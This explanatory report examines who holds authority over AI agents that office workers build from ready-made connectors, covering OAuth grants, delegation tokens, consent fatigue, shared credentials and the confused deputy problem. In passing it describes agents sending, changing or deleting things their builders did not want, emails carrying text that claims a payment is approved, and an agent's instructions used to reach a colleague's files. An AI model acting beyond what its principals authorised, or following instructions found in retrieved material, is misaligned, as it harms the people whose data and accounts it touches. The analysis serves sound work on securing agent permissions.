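# Who holds authority over AI agents that non-programmers build from ready-made connectors

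## Who is involved when a non-programmer builds an agent

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through connected tools, such as searching a mailbox, opening a file, adding an entry to a ledger or sending a message. Building one used to take a programmer, but several office products now let an employee build one by typing a description of the job and picking connectors from a menu. A connector is a ready-made link that lets the agent read from or act in another service, such as a mail provider, a calendar or an accounting system.

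People outside IT departments could already build small apps and automations with "low-code" tools, but they had to learn the tool first. Now, according to TechTarget's *Citizen developers move AI closer to the work*, the main requirement is to understand a problem well enough to describe what should be built. At the consulting firm Ducker Carlisle, the data science and AI specialists had more requests for AI applications than they could handle. About 80 of the firm's 200 employees, from research, sales, HR, finance and other departments, volunteered for a programme to build their own.

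Building an agent has become fairly easy, but it can still be hard to find out who allowed it to read a particular mailbox or change a particular ledger, because several people and companies each control part of its access.

Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* gives the best available figure on how common these agents are. Over 80% of Fortune 500 companies had active agents built in Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, Microsoft's low-code and no-code tools, during the last 28 days of November 2025. Microsoft adds that non-technical employees made many of them. The figure comes from product usage records, which are better than a survey, but an agent in production counts as active if someone used it, or it ran by itself, even once in those four weeks. A company with one active agent therefore counts the same as a company with thousands. Microsoft (2026) has since reported more than 50 million agents in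 Agent 365, its product for keeping track of an organisation's agents, but that total includes agents built by professional developers.

The evidence for individual workers is weaker. Clutch, a directory of business services, surveyed over 1,100 full-time workers in September 2026. *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) states that 64% had tried to build an agent and 95% of those had succeeded. That looks high for workers in general.

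### From a description to a running agent

The main case is ChatGPT workspace agents, which OpenAI launched in April 2026 for organisations that subscribe to ChatGPT. They succeed custom GPTs, an earlier build-it-yourself assistant that OpenAI is retiring. Members of affected Enterprise workspaces have been unable to create new custom GPTs since 26 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). In OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), an engineer at the software company Rippling describes a sales consultant there who built and tested an agent without an engineering team. The agent researches accounts, summarises sales calls and posts briefs on deals to the team's chat room.

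One example will serve throughout. Dana, her colleague Lee and their company are inventions; the product features are real, and the steps follow OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the product's help page. Dana works in finance. Employees email her their receipts, she checks each one against the expense policy in the shared files, and then she records it in the accounting system. She would like an agent to do most of this. (OpenAI's own accounting team has gone further and built an agent that prepares journal entries and balance sheet reconciliations for the month-end close.)

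Dana opens the Agents page in ChatGPT, selects "Create" and describes the job in a few sentences. ChatGPT returns a draft plan. She corrects it and selects "Build this agent", which opens an editing page called the agent builder.

**Picking connectors.** Dana adds connectors for her mailbox, the shared files and the accounting system. OpenAI calls connectors "apps", and other vendors call them tools or integrations. Dana can choose only from those her company has enabled, and we assume these include one for its accounting software. Where no ready-made app exists, a builder can add a custom connection through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data.

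Dana signs in with her mail provider and agrees to let ChatGPT act in her mailbox, without giving ChatGPT her password. This process uses OAuth, a standard designed for granting such access. The provider then issues a token, a digital credential that the connector presents to prove it has been granted access. A token allows a named range of operations, called its scope. For example, "read mail" is one scope and "send mail" is another. In many companies, the sign-in runs through an identity provider, the system that logs staff in to all their software and confirms who they are. For each connection, Dana also chooses whether the agent will use one shared account or the account of whoever is running it.

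Dana writes the agent's instructions in ordinary sentences. She might tell it to query any receipt older than 90 days and to leave claims above a certain sum for her. She can also attach files or add a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for a defined process. By default, the agent asks before taking any action that changes something in an app, such as sending a message or editing a record. Dana can change this setting to "Never ask" or set a custom rule for particular actions. She can also describe a limit in plain language, for instance that the agent may email only addresses at her own company. ChatGPT turns the description into a rule, which she reviews before saving.

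Dana tests the agent in a preview by giving it a sample request, reading its response and adjusting the instructions. When she is satisfied, she selects "Create".

**Sharing.** A workspace agent can be private, available to anyone in the organisation who has the link, or listed in the organisation's directory. The owner can also invite people by name. Dana gives Lee "Can chat" access, which lets him run the agent and see its instructions and tools but not change anything. "Can edit" access would also let him rewrite the instructions, configure supported apps and publish new versions. Dana then adds the agent to the finance team's channel in Slack, a workplace chat service, where it can answer every message or only those that mention it by name. An agent used in Slack can have only shared connections, so people in the channel do not sign in with their own accounts.

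**Scheduling.** Dana sets the agent to run every Friday. It runs on OpenAI's servers, so it carries on when she is on holiday.

Other products follow much the same order. In Notion, a workspace for documents and databases, the builder describes the job in a chat and reviews the instructions, triggers and access that Notion's AI drafts. Notion's *What are Custom Agents?* lists triggers that need no deliberate request, such as a new page in a database, a comment or an emoji reaction to a Slack message. Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Agent Builder are products of the same kind.

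### The people and companies around the agent

Dana is the builder, who assembles the agent and writes its instructions. Products also use the terms "maker", "creator" or "author" for this role, and several people can share it. OpenAI allows any number of editors but reserves some powers for the owner, such as deleting the agent and deciding who else may edit it.

Lee is a user, and so is anyone in the channel who sends the agent a request. Someone can also become a user without meaning to. Notion warns that people with no access to an agent may still trigger it by posting in a Slack channel it monitors.

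The administrator sets the rules for the organisation's accounts and software. In ChatGPT, an administrator can separately allow members to run agents, build them, publish them in the directory, and publish them with connections that use the builder's own account. OpenAI left workspace agents off by default for Enterprise customers at launch, while Notion makes Custom Agents available to everyone in a workspace unless an administrator on its Enterprise plan restricts who may create them. More than one administrator may be involved. Dana's agent cannot join the channel until whoever runs Slack at her company allows it, and that person may have no role in ChatGPT.

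In Dana's case, OpenAI runs the agent platform, the product in which she builds and runs the agent, and also develops the language model that makes the agent's choices. In Notion, different companies usually hold these roles, since a builder can pick a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, or let Notion choose. The choice of model affects who holds the data. When an agent runs on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic may store the prompts and responses for a time, while the developers of the other models available in Notion do not store them. Notion therefore requires an administrator to enable Claude Fable 5 before anyone can select it.

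Each connector links the agent to a connected service. Dana's are the mail provider, the company that stores the shared files, and the vendor of the accounting system. These services hold the records. When the agent sends a request with a token, the service carries it out or refuses it.

Agents also handle data from people who take no part in building or using them. An employee who emailed Dana a hotel bill expected Dana to read it, and the supplier whose bank details appear on an invoice expected the same. Neither of them knows about the agent, and the build process includes no step for consulting them. In the Clutch survey that Tilo reports, 73% of builders gave their agents access to customer or client data, and 49% gave them access to employee or HR data. An agent's output can also reach people who couldn't see its sources. Anyone with access to a Notion agent can see its output, even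 when that output draws on a private Slack channel they cannot open.

A personal agent involves fewer parties. OpenAI released personal agents called dots in September 2026 and extended them to ChatGPT Plus, its ordinary paid plan, on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a price cut on a television its owner bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. One person set up the agent, runs it and holds the accounts it works in, so that person's permission is usually the one that counts. The shop is still a separate party, as is everyone whose messages are in the owner's inbox.

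### Access, authority and instructions

When someone asks whether Dana's agent "has the authority" to do something, they may be asking whether the agent is able to do it, whether anyone with the right to decide has allowed it, or whose instructions the agent is following.

Access is what the agent can technically read or do. It depends on the connectors, the scopes of the tokens and the rights of the accounts behind them. Suppose Dana's login to the accounting system lets her record expense claims and release payments, and the connector's scope covers both. Her agent can then release payments, even if she didn't intend it to.

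Authority is what the agent may do because someone entitled to decide has allowed it. Suppose Dana's manager has agreed to let her automate the recording of claims, but nobody responsible for payments has heard of the agent. The agent then has access to the payment function but no authority to use it. Conversely, if the administrator had never enabled the accounting connector, the agent would have had the manager's permission to record claims but no means of doing so.

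*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the technical research, defines four terms for discussing authority over agents. Authority covers the resources that a principal (a person, an agent or a service) may access and the effects it may produce. A permission is a unit of policy that allows one specific operation or kind of access. A grant, or authorisation, delegates part of the user's authority to an agent, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant.

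Dana's authority is what her job allows her to do with the company's books. "May record an expense claim" is a permission. She makes a grant when she sets the agent to work on claims, and she gives an approval when she clicks "yes" before it sends an email. By definition, a grant can delegate only part of the authority Dana already has. If careless sharing settings let her account open a folder of salary records, she has no authority over those records to pass on, even though her agent can read them. The definition of authority doesn't specify who decides what a principal "may" do, and in a company with several administrators and managers, that is often what people dispute.

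Zhou and Zhang also explain why approving a task constrains an agent less than it seems to. The user normally states a goal, and the agent picks the operations. In their example, an assistant has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which means disclosing them to another company. Both routes produce the report, so a finished report is no evidence that the agent stayed within the authority it was given. Permission also has to be established again at each boundary the data crosses. Dana is allowed to read a claim and record it in the accounts, but whether her agent may post the claim's details in the team channel is a separate decision.

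Builders can try to limit an agent's access to what is authorized, and ChatGPT lets them set plain-language limits for this purpose. These limits restrict the requests an agent can make to an app but don't filter what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder blocks mailbox searches for the word "confidential", but a different, permitted search can still return an email containing it. Builders may also know less about their agents' access than they think. In the Clutch survey, 74% of employees said they knew exactly what data their agents could reach, yet 49% reported that an agent had sent something it shouldn't have, and 42% that one had deleted or changed something it shouldn't have. These are self-reports, and the actions could range from a clumsy email to a leak, but each report describes an agent that was able to do something its builder didn't want.

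A separate question is whose instructions the agent follows. Dana wrote its standing instructions, Lee types requests, and the emails it opens contain text that may, for example, say a claim is already approved and needs paying today. In Zhou and Zhang's view, material that an agent retrieves may supply facts for its work, but that does not give the material authority to approve anything. Lee's position is less clear, because Dana invited him to use the agent. Suppose he asks it, in the channel, what another colleague claimed for a trip to Lisbon. The agent can find the receipt in Dana's mailbox, and Lee is a legitimate user making an ordinary request, but nobody at the company has decided whether he may see the answer.

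## How connecting an account gives the agent permission

When Dana connects her mailbox, she signs in and then clicks "Allow" on a consent page. She may later set limits inside ChatGPT, but that click is the only decision she makes with her mail provider. Everything the agent does in her mailbox on each Friday run depends on the permission she gave with it.

### One grant from request to expiry

OAuth begins when ChatGPT sends Dana's browser to the mail provider with a request that identifies ChatGPT, lists the scopes it is asking for and gives the address to send her back to. The connector's developer, not Dana, chose those scopes in advance, often from several that would have worked. Google publishes the scopes that would authorise each method in 517 of its APIs (the interfaces through which other software uses its services). *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes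 that any one of them is enough and that Google leaves the choice to the developer. A connector that only has to find receipts could ask for permission to read mail, or for a broader permission that also covers sending and deleting it. Developers don't always pick the narrower one. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a study by Dimova and colleagues in which 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web requested scopes they didn't need.

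Next, the provider must confirm that the person at the browser is Dana. It asks for her password or sends her to her company's identity provider, which runs the checks the company requires. The provider or the company logs the sign-in.

The provider then shows Dana a consent screen that names ChatGPT and describes the scopes in ordinary words, such as "read your email" and "send email on your behalf". She can accept or cancel. (In some companies an administrator has already accepted for everyone, so employees never see this screen.) If she accepts, the provider stores a record of the grant with her account, the application, the scopes and the date. The application listed is ordinarily ChatGPT, and the record doesn't include Dana's expense agent or her reason for connecting the mailbox.

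The provider's and ChatGPT's software complete this stage without any human decision. The provider sends Dana's browser back to ChatGPT with an authorization code, a short-lived string that works once. ChatGPT's server then exchanges the code for tokens directly with the provider, which keeps the tokens out of the browser, where other software might read them. A safeguard called PKCE prevents a thief who copies the code from using it. ChatGPT includes a scrambled version of a secret in its first request and must produce the secret itself at the exchange.

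The exchange usually yields two tokens. The access token goes with each request to the mailbox and typically lasts about an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer and is used only to get new access tokens. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) explain in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user was away. Dana's agent can therefore read receipts while she is on holiday.

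On Friday the agent chooses a search, such as one for messages with "invoice" in the subject line, and the connector sends it to the provider with the access token. The provider checks that the token is genuine and current, and that its scope covers searching. It can't check whether the search has anything to do with expenses. OAuth tokens are commonly bearer tokens, which anyone holding them can use. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the service can't distinguish an action taken with such a token from any other action that the token's scope permits. The provider can log the call, the account and the application, but an investigator would need ChatGPT's records to find out which agent made the call or who started the run.

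When the access token expires, ChatGPT uses the refresh token to get a new access token, without showing Dana anything. This continues until someone withdraws the grant or the provider's rules end it.

### The second connection behind an MCP server

Connectors built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) use the same flow. The agent platform runs an MCP client, which connects to an MCP server that offers tools such as "create expense claim". The protocol's first design had no authentication, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards. After feedback from developers, MCP adopted OAuth 2.1, a newer version of OAuth in which PKCE is compulsory.

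Suppose Dana's company adds an MCP server for its travel-booking system. Dana signs in and consents, and ChatGPT receives a token for the MCP server. But the bookings are in a separate system behind that server, and the server needs its own access to it. South's white paper identifies a gap here, because MCP's authorization rules cover only the connection between client and server. A server's access to the service behind it often depends on custom work by whoever built the server.

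Dana can't see that second connection on her consent screen. One server might send her to the booking system to consent again, then use a token limited to her own trips. Another might use a single company account that can open everyone's trips, and rely on its own code to return only hers. The white paper describes an extension to MCP that would help with the first design. It would let the server send Dana's browser to a trusted page outside the agent platform, where she could approve access without exposing her credentials to the platform.

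### What the consent leaves open

Dana gave ChatGPT permission to read and send mail so that it could handle expenses. The provider recorded the permissions but not their purpose. Sharma and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between operators, such as "transfer money", and operations, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". A person who wants the operation has to grant the operator, and the bank isn't told that the permission is meant for a single payment of $100 to Bob. Similarly, Dana's "send mail" scope allows ChatGPT to send a polite query about a missing receipt, but also to forward her whole inbox to a stranger.

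A general limit doesn't solve this. If an administrator caps the agent at $500 per transaction and a user tells it to pay $100, a payment of $499 is within the cap but exceeds what the user allowed.

Even when someone has written the purpose down, the credential that reaches the service may not include it. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The policy is correct, but the system that issues the credential reduces it to a general permission to send mail. The mail service can then validate the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

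The user also grants access before the agent has a plan. This was less of a problem for phone apps, because a developer knew beforehand that an app needed the camera and could ask for it at installation. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that asking in advance often fails for agents, because their needs emerge as they work. When Dana clicked "Allow", she may have pictured the agent opening messages with receipts attached. One Friday it finds a hotel bill with no date and searches two years of her correspondence to find out when she took the trip. The permission she gave covers that search, whether or not she would have agreed to it.

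The grant also doesn't cover who else may use the agent. It identifies Dana's account and one application, but not Lee. OAuth's designers had individual users in mind, and South's white paper finds no popular protocol for agents that serve several people with different permissions. Whether Lee's requests use Dana's token depends on a ChatGPT setting that Dana's mail provider never sees.

### Acting as Dana or on behalf of Dana

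If the agent uses a credential that identifies only Dana, it is impersonating her: the service sees Dana and nobody else. Under delegation, the credential identifies both the person and the agent. A delegated token for the mailbox might contain the following:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "expense-agent" },
  "aud": "mail-service",
  "scope": "mail.read mail.send",
  "exp": 1796378400
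}
```

The "sub" entry, short for subject, identifies the person whose authority the agent is using. The "act" entry, short for actor, identifies the software making the request. The remaining entries give the service that should accept the token, the permitted operations and the expiry time (10:00 UTC on 4 December 2026, written as a count of seconds). Without the "act" entry, this would be an impersonation token.

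OAuth already has an extension for this, called token exchange. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes that it can represent both impersonation and delegation. Yet services often log an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it, according to South's white paper. Some services also record which application made the call. Dana's provider could then tell ChatGPT's messages from those she typed herself, but if she had built three agents in ChatGPT, the provider couldn't tell which one had sent a message.

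Many organisations don't yet give agents their own identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 21.9% for those that do. The others run agents on shared keys (45.6%) or on credentials inherited from people.

This kind of delegation gives a better record of who is acting for whom, but it does little to restrain the agent. The sample token still allows the agent to send any email to anyone.

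South and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version in January 2025, with three tokens. The first is the ID token that a sign-in service already issues to identify Dana. The second identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The third is a new token, which they call a delegation token. Dana would sign in, register her agent with the sign-in service and then sign a delegation token that refers to the other two. Any company that trusted the sign-in service could verify that Dana had authorised this agent. The delegation token would include conditions such as an expiry time or an address for checking whether she had withdrawn it. It could also carry a summary of the agent's goal, limits on its scope and an address for audit logs.

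Dana's mail provider would therefore know that an expense agent was working for her, that its job was limited to receipts, and that its permission expired at the end of the month. Today the provider knows only that ChatGPT may read and send her mail. But a mail server can't reliably restrict an agent to receipts. South and colleagues recognise this, and separate task scoping (which jobs the agent may do) from resource scoping (which files, tools and data it may use). They recommend building on resource scoping, because a computer can check a rule about a folder, whereas people disagree about what counts as "sensitive data".

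South and colleagues would still let users set limits in plain language. In their example, a user allows an agent into the directories for "projectAlpha" but not into the financial folders. A language model turns that sentence into formal access rules, which the user corrects and approves. ChatGPT's plain-language limits now work in a similar way, except that ChatGPT applies the resulting rule itself. Under the proposal, the service holding the data could see the limits too, but only if mail providers and accounting vendors agree to accept the new token. South and colleagues also did not settle how reliably a model can translate users' sentences into rules.

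### How well people limit what they grant

People who don't program were giving software standing access to their accounts long before AI agents. IFTTT ("If This Then That") let them write rules, then called recipes, in which an event in one service triggers an action in another. *Decoupled-IFTTT* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2017) reported the first empirical analysis of how IFTTT obtained permission. In April 2016, IFTTT connected to 297 kinds of service and device, 80 of them physical, and offered more than 200,000 recipes, many of them written by users. It requested scopes through OAuth and kept the resulting tokens, which Fernandes and colleagues considered a significant long-term risk to users' data and devices. *Walnut* (2020), which proposed a platform that users would need to trust less, explained that IFTTT's tokens were broad enough for a misbehaving platform to create malicious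 rules of its own.

A rule could also cause trouble while working as written. *Program Analysis of Commodity IoT Applications for Security and Privacy* (2018) gives the example of a rule that turns on a light in response to a tweet, which lets an untrusted source control a device in someone's home. Still, the user of an IFTTT rule could read what it would do and when. Dana has given ChatGPT the same kind of standing access, but no fixed rule determines how her agent will use it.

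More recently, Wu and colleagues studied whether people can judge what an agent needs. They analysed answers from 203 people in the United States, who each trained an imaginary assistant by making 20 decisions about sharing data. In five of those decisions, the assistant requested data the task didn't require. Only 3% of participants never shared more than a task needed, and nobody got every decision right. Participants shared unneeded data 78.2% of the time when they mistook it for necessary data, and refused to share it 62.5% of the time when they recognised it as unneeded.

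Participants did consider how sensitive the information was. They withheld their Social Security numbers in 46.3% of cases where the task needed them, but needlessly gave away the name of their Slack workspace in 88.9% of cases. Wu and colleagues had first asked everyone about privacy and warned them that the assistant might collect too much, which should have made them more careful than usual, although they may have been less careful because none of their real data was at risk.

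Dana needs the same skill when she reads the consent screen. She can tell from "Read your email" how sensitive the access is, but not whether the agent needs all of it.

### Consent fatigue and the proposed cures

With OAuth, users grant permission once, so the request has to be broad. Narrower requests would have to be more frequent, and people who face too many requests stop reading them and approve by reflex, a problem known as consent fatigue. South's white paper gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget around to get more clicks. Within seconds, that instruction could lead to hundreds of calls to adjust bids, pause campaigns and transfer funds, too many for anyone to review.

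The evidence of fatigue among agent users is fairly strong, though it comes mostly from technical settings. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 people who use agents. Only three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 clicked "Always Allow" to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without explaining its effect. Because the study covers only reported problems, it can't show how often approval works. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) observes that each "Always Allow" click widens what an agent may do, and that the products it studied have no principled way of narrowing it again.

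Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes wouldn't help. A scope such as "transfer up to $500" still doesn't specify the recipient, and the number of scopes multiplies with every detail someone tries to add. Some details don't exist yet when the user consents. If she asks an agent to move a quarter of her balance at one bank to another, nobody knows the amount until the first bank reports the balance. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can include exact details such as the amount and recipient, but each call then needs its own authorization, which brings back the stream of prompts. Dana might still reasonably prefer "read mail" to "read, send and delete mail", and a connector should offer her that choice, but making scopes much finer than that would make fatigue worse.

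People could also write standing rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 11 of which belonged to the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let routine actions through and referred the others to the participant. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

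The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but gave the weakest protection. Participants with rules blocked about 40% of the unassigned actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed everything and 54% in the group with the model. They had put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the unassigned actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything.

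Some of those approvals may have been sensible. All 31 participants in the rules group who received a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many travellers would want that. Yan also assigned some later recruits directly to the rules group instead of at random, and the difference between that group and the group with the model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Fatigue doesn't easily explain the result either, since the people with the most prompts refused the most, although they spent only about two minutes on the prompts, which may be too short to tire anyone. The experiment does count against the hope that people will settle matters in advance if given the chance.

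Approvals that carry over within limits look more promising. *Options, Not Clicks* introduces ConLeash, a system that reuses an approval only for later calls within the same boundary. It let 41.9% of calls through without a new prompt, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it to ordinary approvals. The group was small and recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, but the system reduces the number of prompts without treating one approval as permission for everything.

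The most radical proposal is to authorise the task itself. In PAuth, a system built by Sharma and colleagues, a user might write "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". From this, Chase works out that it should receive a request to pay Citi a quarter of the Citi balance. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter the figure on the way. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but stops one of $101 and asks the user. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls that the researchers had tampered with. Of the legitimate tasks, 44 needed at least three calls, and without PAuth a user would have had to check each call.

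PAuth would spare people many permission prompts, but it relies on them reading every task carefully before submitting it. Each service must also run a language model that can interpret the task, and the task must be unambiguous. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that tasks can be ambiguous in practice, and that a manipulated prompt might request more than the user intended. It recommends measuring wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as the attacks blocked. Dana's instructions would be hard for PAuth to handle because "Record the receipts that comply with our policy" calls for judgement about each receipt, and the accounting system has no formula for working out in advance which entries to expect.

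Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that none fully met all three of their criteria: low effort for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, connecting test Gmail accounts to the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots. The five agents mostly offered either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that the user had little control over.

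## Whose access a shared agent uses

Dana's agent has to open a mailbox or a file to answer Lee's question about the Lisbon trip, and when Dana built the agent, she chose whose access it would use. An agent can use the account of whoever is running it (the user's credentials), the account of the person who built it, no matter who is running it (the builder's credentials), or permissions that belong to the agent rather than to any person (the agent's own access). If Dana's agent used Lee's account, it would search his mailbox and find no Lisbon receipt, but if it used Dana's, it would find the receipt and tell him the amount.

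### The three arrangements in current products

In Copilot Studio, a builder who wants the agent to use each user's account selects "End user credentials". When Lee's request needs a connected service, the agent shows him a sign-in card or a link and then acts under his identity. If he has already signed in to Teams with an account that works for that service, the agent may use that session and skip the prompt. By design, the agent can't do anything for Lee that his own account doesn't allow. He can later withdraw the permission on a connections page. ChatGPT's version of this setting is called "End-user account".

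Running a shared agent on each user's own account works well when all the users have their own material, as with an agent that prepares people for the day's meetings. It works badly for expenses because employees send their receipts to Dana, so an agent running on Lee's account wouldn't find them in his mailbox. Lee would also need his own login to the accounting system, with permission to record claims.

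If the agent uses the builder's credentials, Dana signs in once and every later run uses her account. Copilot Studio calls these "Maker-provided credentials". Microsoft's security researchers warned customers in February 2026 that every user of such an agent "inherits the maker's permissions".

ChatGPT's alternative to the end-user account is the "Agent-owned account", a name that can mislead because the account may belong to the builder. OpenAI advises builders to connect a service account, meaning one created for software rather than for a person. But a builder such as Dana can also sign in with her personal account, and ChatGPT will still describe the connection as agent-owned. The agent then uses her credentials. OpenAI warns that people who run such an agent may reach the data in the builder's account.

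Notion's general assistant, Notion Agent, uses the permissions of the person asking, but a Custom Agent has its own. According to Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions*, a Custom Agent inherits no permissions from its creator or its users. The builder chooses which pages and databases it can open and whether it can view, comment on or edit each one. The builder can also give it access to every page in the workspace, but that access is view-only and requires accepting a warning first.

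A Notion Custom Agent still depends on people's access. Notion's *Custom Agents security features* explains that each resource the agent uses must be accessible to at least one person who can edit the agent. If all the editors lose that access, the agent stops. Someone must also connect each outside service, such as Slack or a mailbox, and only that person can later widen what the connection allows. If Dana connects her mailbox, for example, the agent uses its own permissions for Notion pages but hers for the mail.

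Microsoft (2026) also offers agents a dedicated identity, called Entra Agent ID, with its own permissions and audit trail. In Dataverse, Microsoft's database for business applications, administrators can assign security roles to the agent itself. But Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* notes that in some channels, agents still call connectors through the older connector sign-in. For those calls, the company's Conditional Access rules, which can block a sign-in that looks risky, don't yet apply to the agent's identity. An agent could therefore have its own identity and still open the ledger with Dana's account.

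### Counting the files

In a hypothetical example, Dana can open 400 files on the company's shared drive and Lee can open 150. Both can open 120 of the same files, which leaves 280 that only Dana can open and 30 that only Lee can.

When Lee runs the agent, it can reach one of three sets of files: Dana's, Lee's, or those the agent has been given for itself. Its exposure is the files in that set that Lee could not have opened without the agent.

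| Arrangement | Files within reach when Lee runs the agent | Of those, closed to Lee | Lee's own files out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's credentials | 150 (L) | 0 | 0 |
| Builder's credentials | 400 (D) | 280 | 30 |
| Agent's own access, 60 files | 60 (A) | 40 | 130 |

With Lee's credentials, the agent exposes no files that he can't already open. With Dana's, it can reach all 400 of her files. Lee can already open 120 of them, so the agent exposes the other 280 to him. In the last row, someone has given the agent 60 files, of which Lee can already open 20, so it exposes 40.

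These numbers are upper limits, because Lee sees a file's contents only if his request leads the agent to the file and the model includes the contents in its reply. Dana might also instruct the agent not to discuss salaries, but that wouldn't change the numbers in the table, since the agent could still open the salary files. If the connection allows editing, the same subtraction gives the files that Lee could change through the agent but not on his own.

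The exposure also depends on who uses the agent. An intern who can open only ten files, all of them among Dana's, would gain access to 390 more through an agent that uses Dana's credentials. When Dana shares the agent with more people, it can still open only the same 400 files, but the exposure grows with each person who has less access than she does.

In the table, the agent with its own access exposes few files only because somebody limited it to 60. A service account that can open all 5,000 files on the drive, including the 150 Lee can already open, would expose the other 4,850 to him, far more than Dana's account does. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar agent that serves developers across a company using the company's own credentials. A developer who has no access to a code repository can get its contents by asking the agent.

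### The confused deputy

Programmers met this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept a file in SYSX of statistics on which language features people used, so Tymshare let it write to any file in that directory.

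Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing file.

Hardy found a problem with each of the obvious repairs. If the compiler refused to write debugging output anywhere in SYSX, it would block people who had legitimate access to that directory. If it refused to write only to the billing file, other sensitive files would remain unprotected, and somebody would have to revise the compiler every time a new one appeared. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the licence Tymshare gave it. The compiler needed the licence to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but it could not indicate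 which one it was using.

Dana's agent is in the same position when it uses her credentials. Lee chooses what to ask for, as the customer chose the file name, and Dana's token gives the agent access, as the licence did. The mail provider checks the token and finds it valid.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines an agent as a confused deputy when, at a user's request, it opens a resource that it has permission to access but the user doesn't. The paper's example is an employee who types "show me all employee salaries" to an agent with administrative access to the HR database. By this definition, when Lee runs an agent that uses Dana's credentials, it could become a confused deputy for 280 files. The number is 40 for an agent with its own access to 60 files, and zero for an agent that uses Lee's credentials.

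I would be wrong to treat all of those cases as accidents, however, and Hardy's story shows why.

The compiler was supposed to write to a statistics file on every customer's behalf, even if the customer couldn't write to it directly. The accident happened because the licence covered the whole directory when the job needed only one file. An agent's access can be too broad in the same way. If the company wants Lee to get answers from the expense policy, an agent that opens the policy for him is working as intended, even if he can't open the file himself. But the same agent shouldn't read him the salary list. The formal test gives the same result for both files because it compares permissions and leaves out what anyone with authority over the files had decided.

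Hardy's colleagues first tried a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. Some of their programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise its use. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file and nothing else in SYSX. The customer would supply a capability for the output file, which he could do only if he had access to that file.

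A builder can partly imitate this in ChatGPT, because she sets the account separately for each connection. Dana could use a service account that opens only the expense policy, and have the agent use each person's own account for mail. When Lee used the agent, it would read the policy through the service account and everything else from his own mailbox. The separation isn't complete, since one model handles both in one conversation and could paste text from the shared folder into an email it sends as Lee. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that an agent's decisions depend on its prompt and vary from run to run, whereas Hardy could read the compiler's code to find each place where it wrote a file.

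Using Lee's credentials prevents him from borrowing Dana's access, but it could let Dana use his. Hardy mentions this risk in passing as the related problem of Trojan horses, in which a program written by one person runs with another person's authority. Dana wrote the agent's instructions, and the agent follows them using Lee's account when he runs it. She could tell it to copy anything it finds about bonuses into a folder she can open, and so get at the 30 files that are closed to her. In ChatGPT, Lee can read the instructions before he runs the agent, but he may not think to do so.

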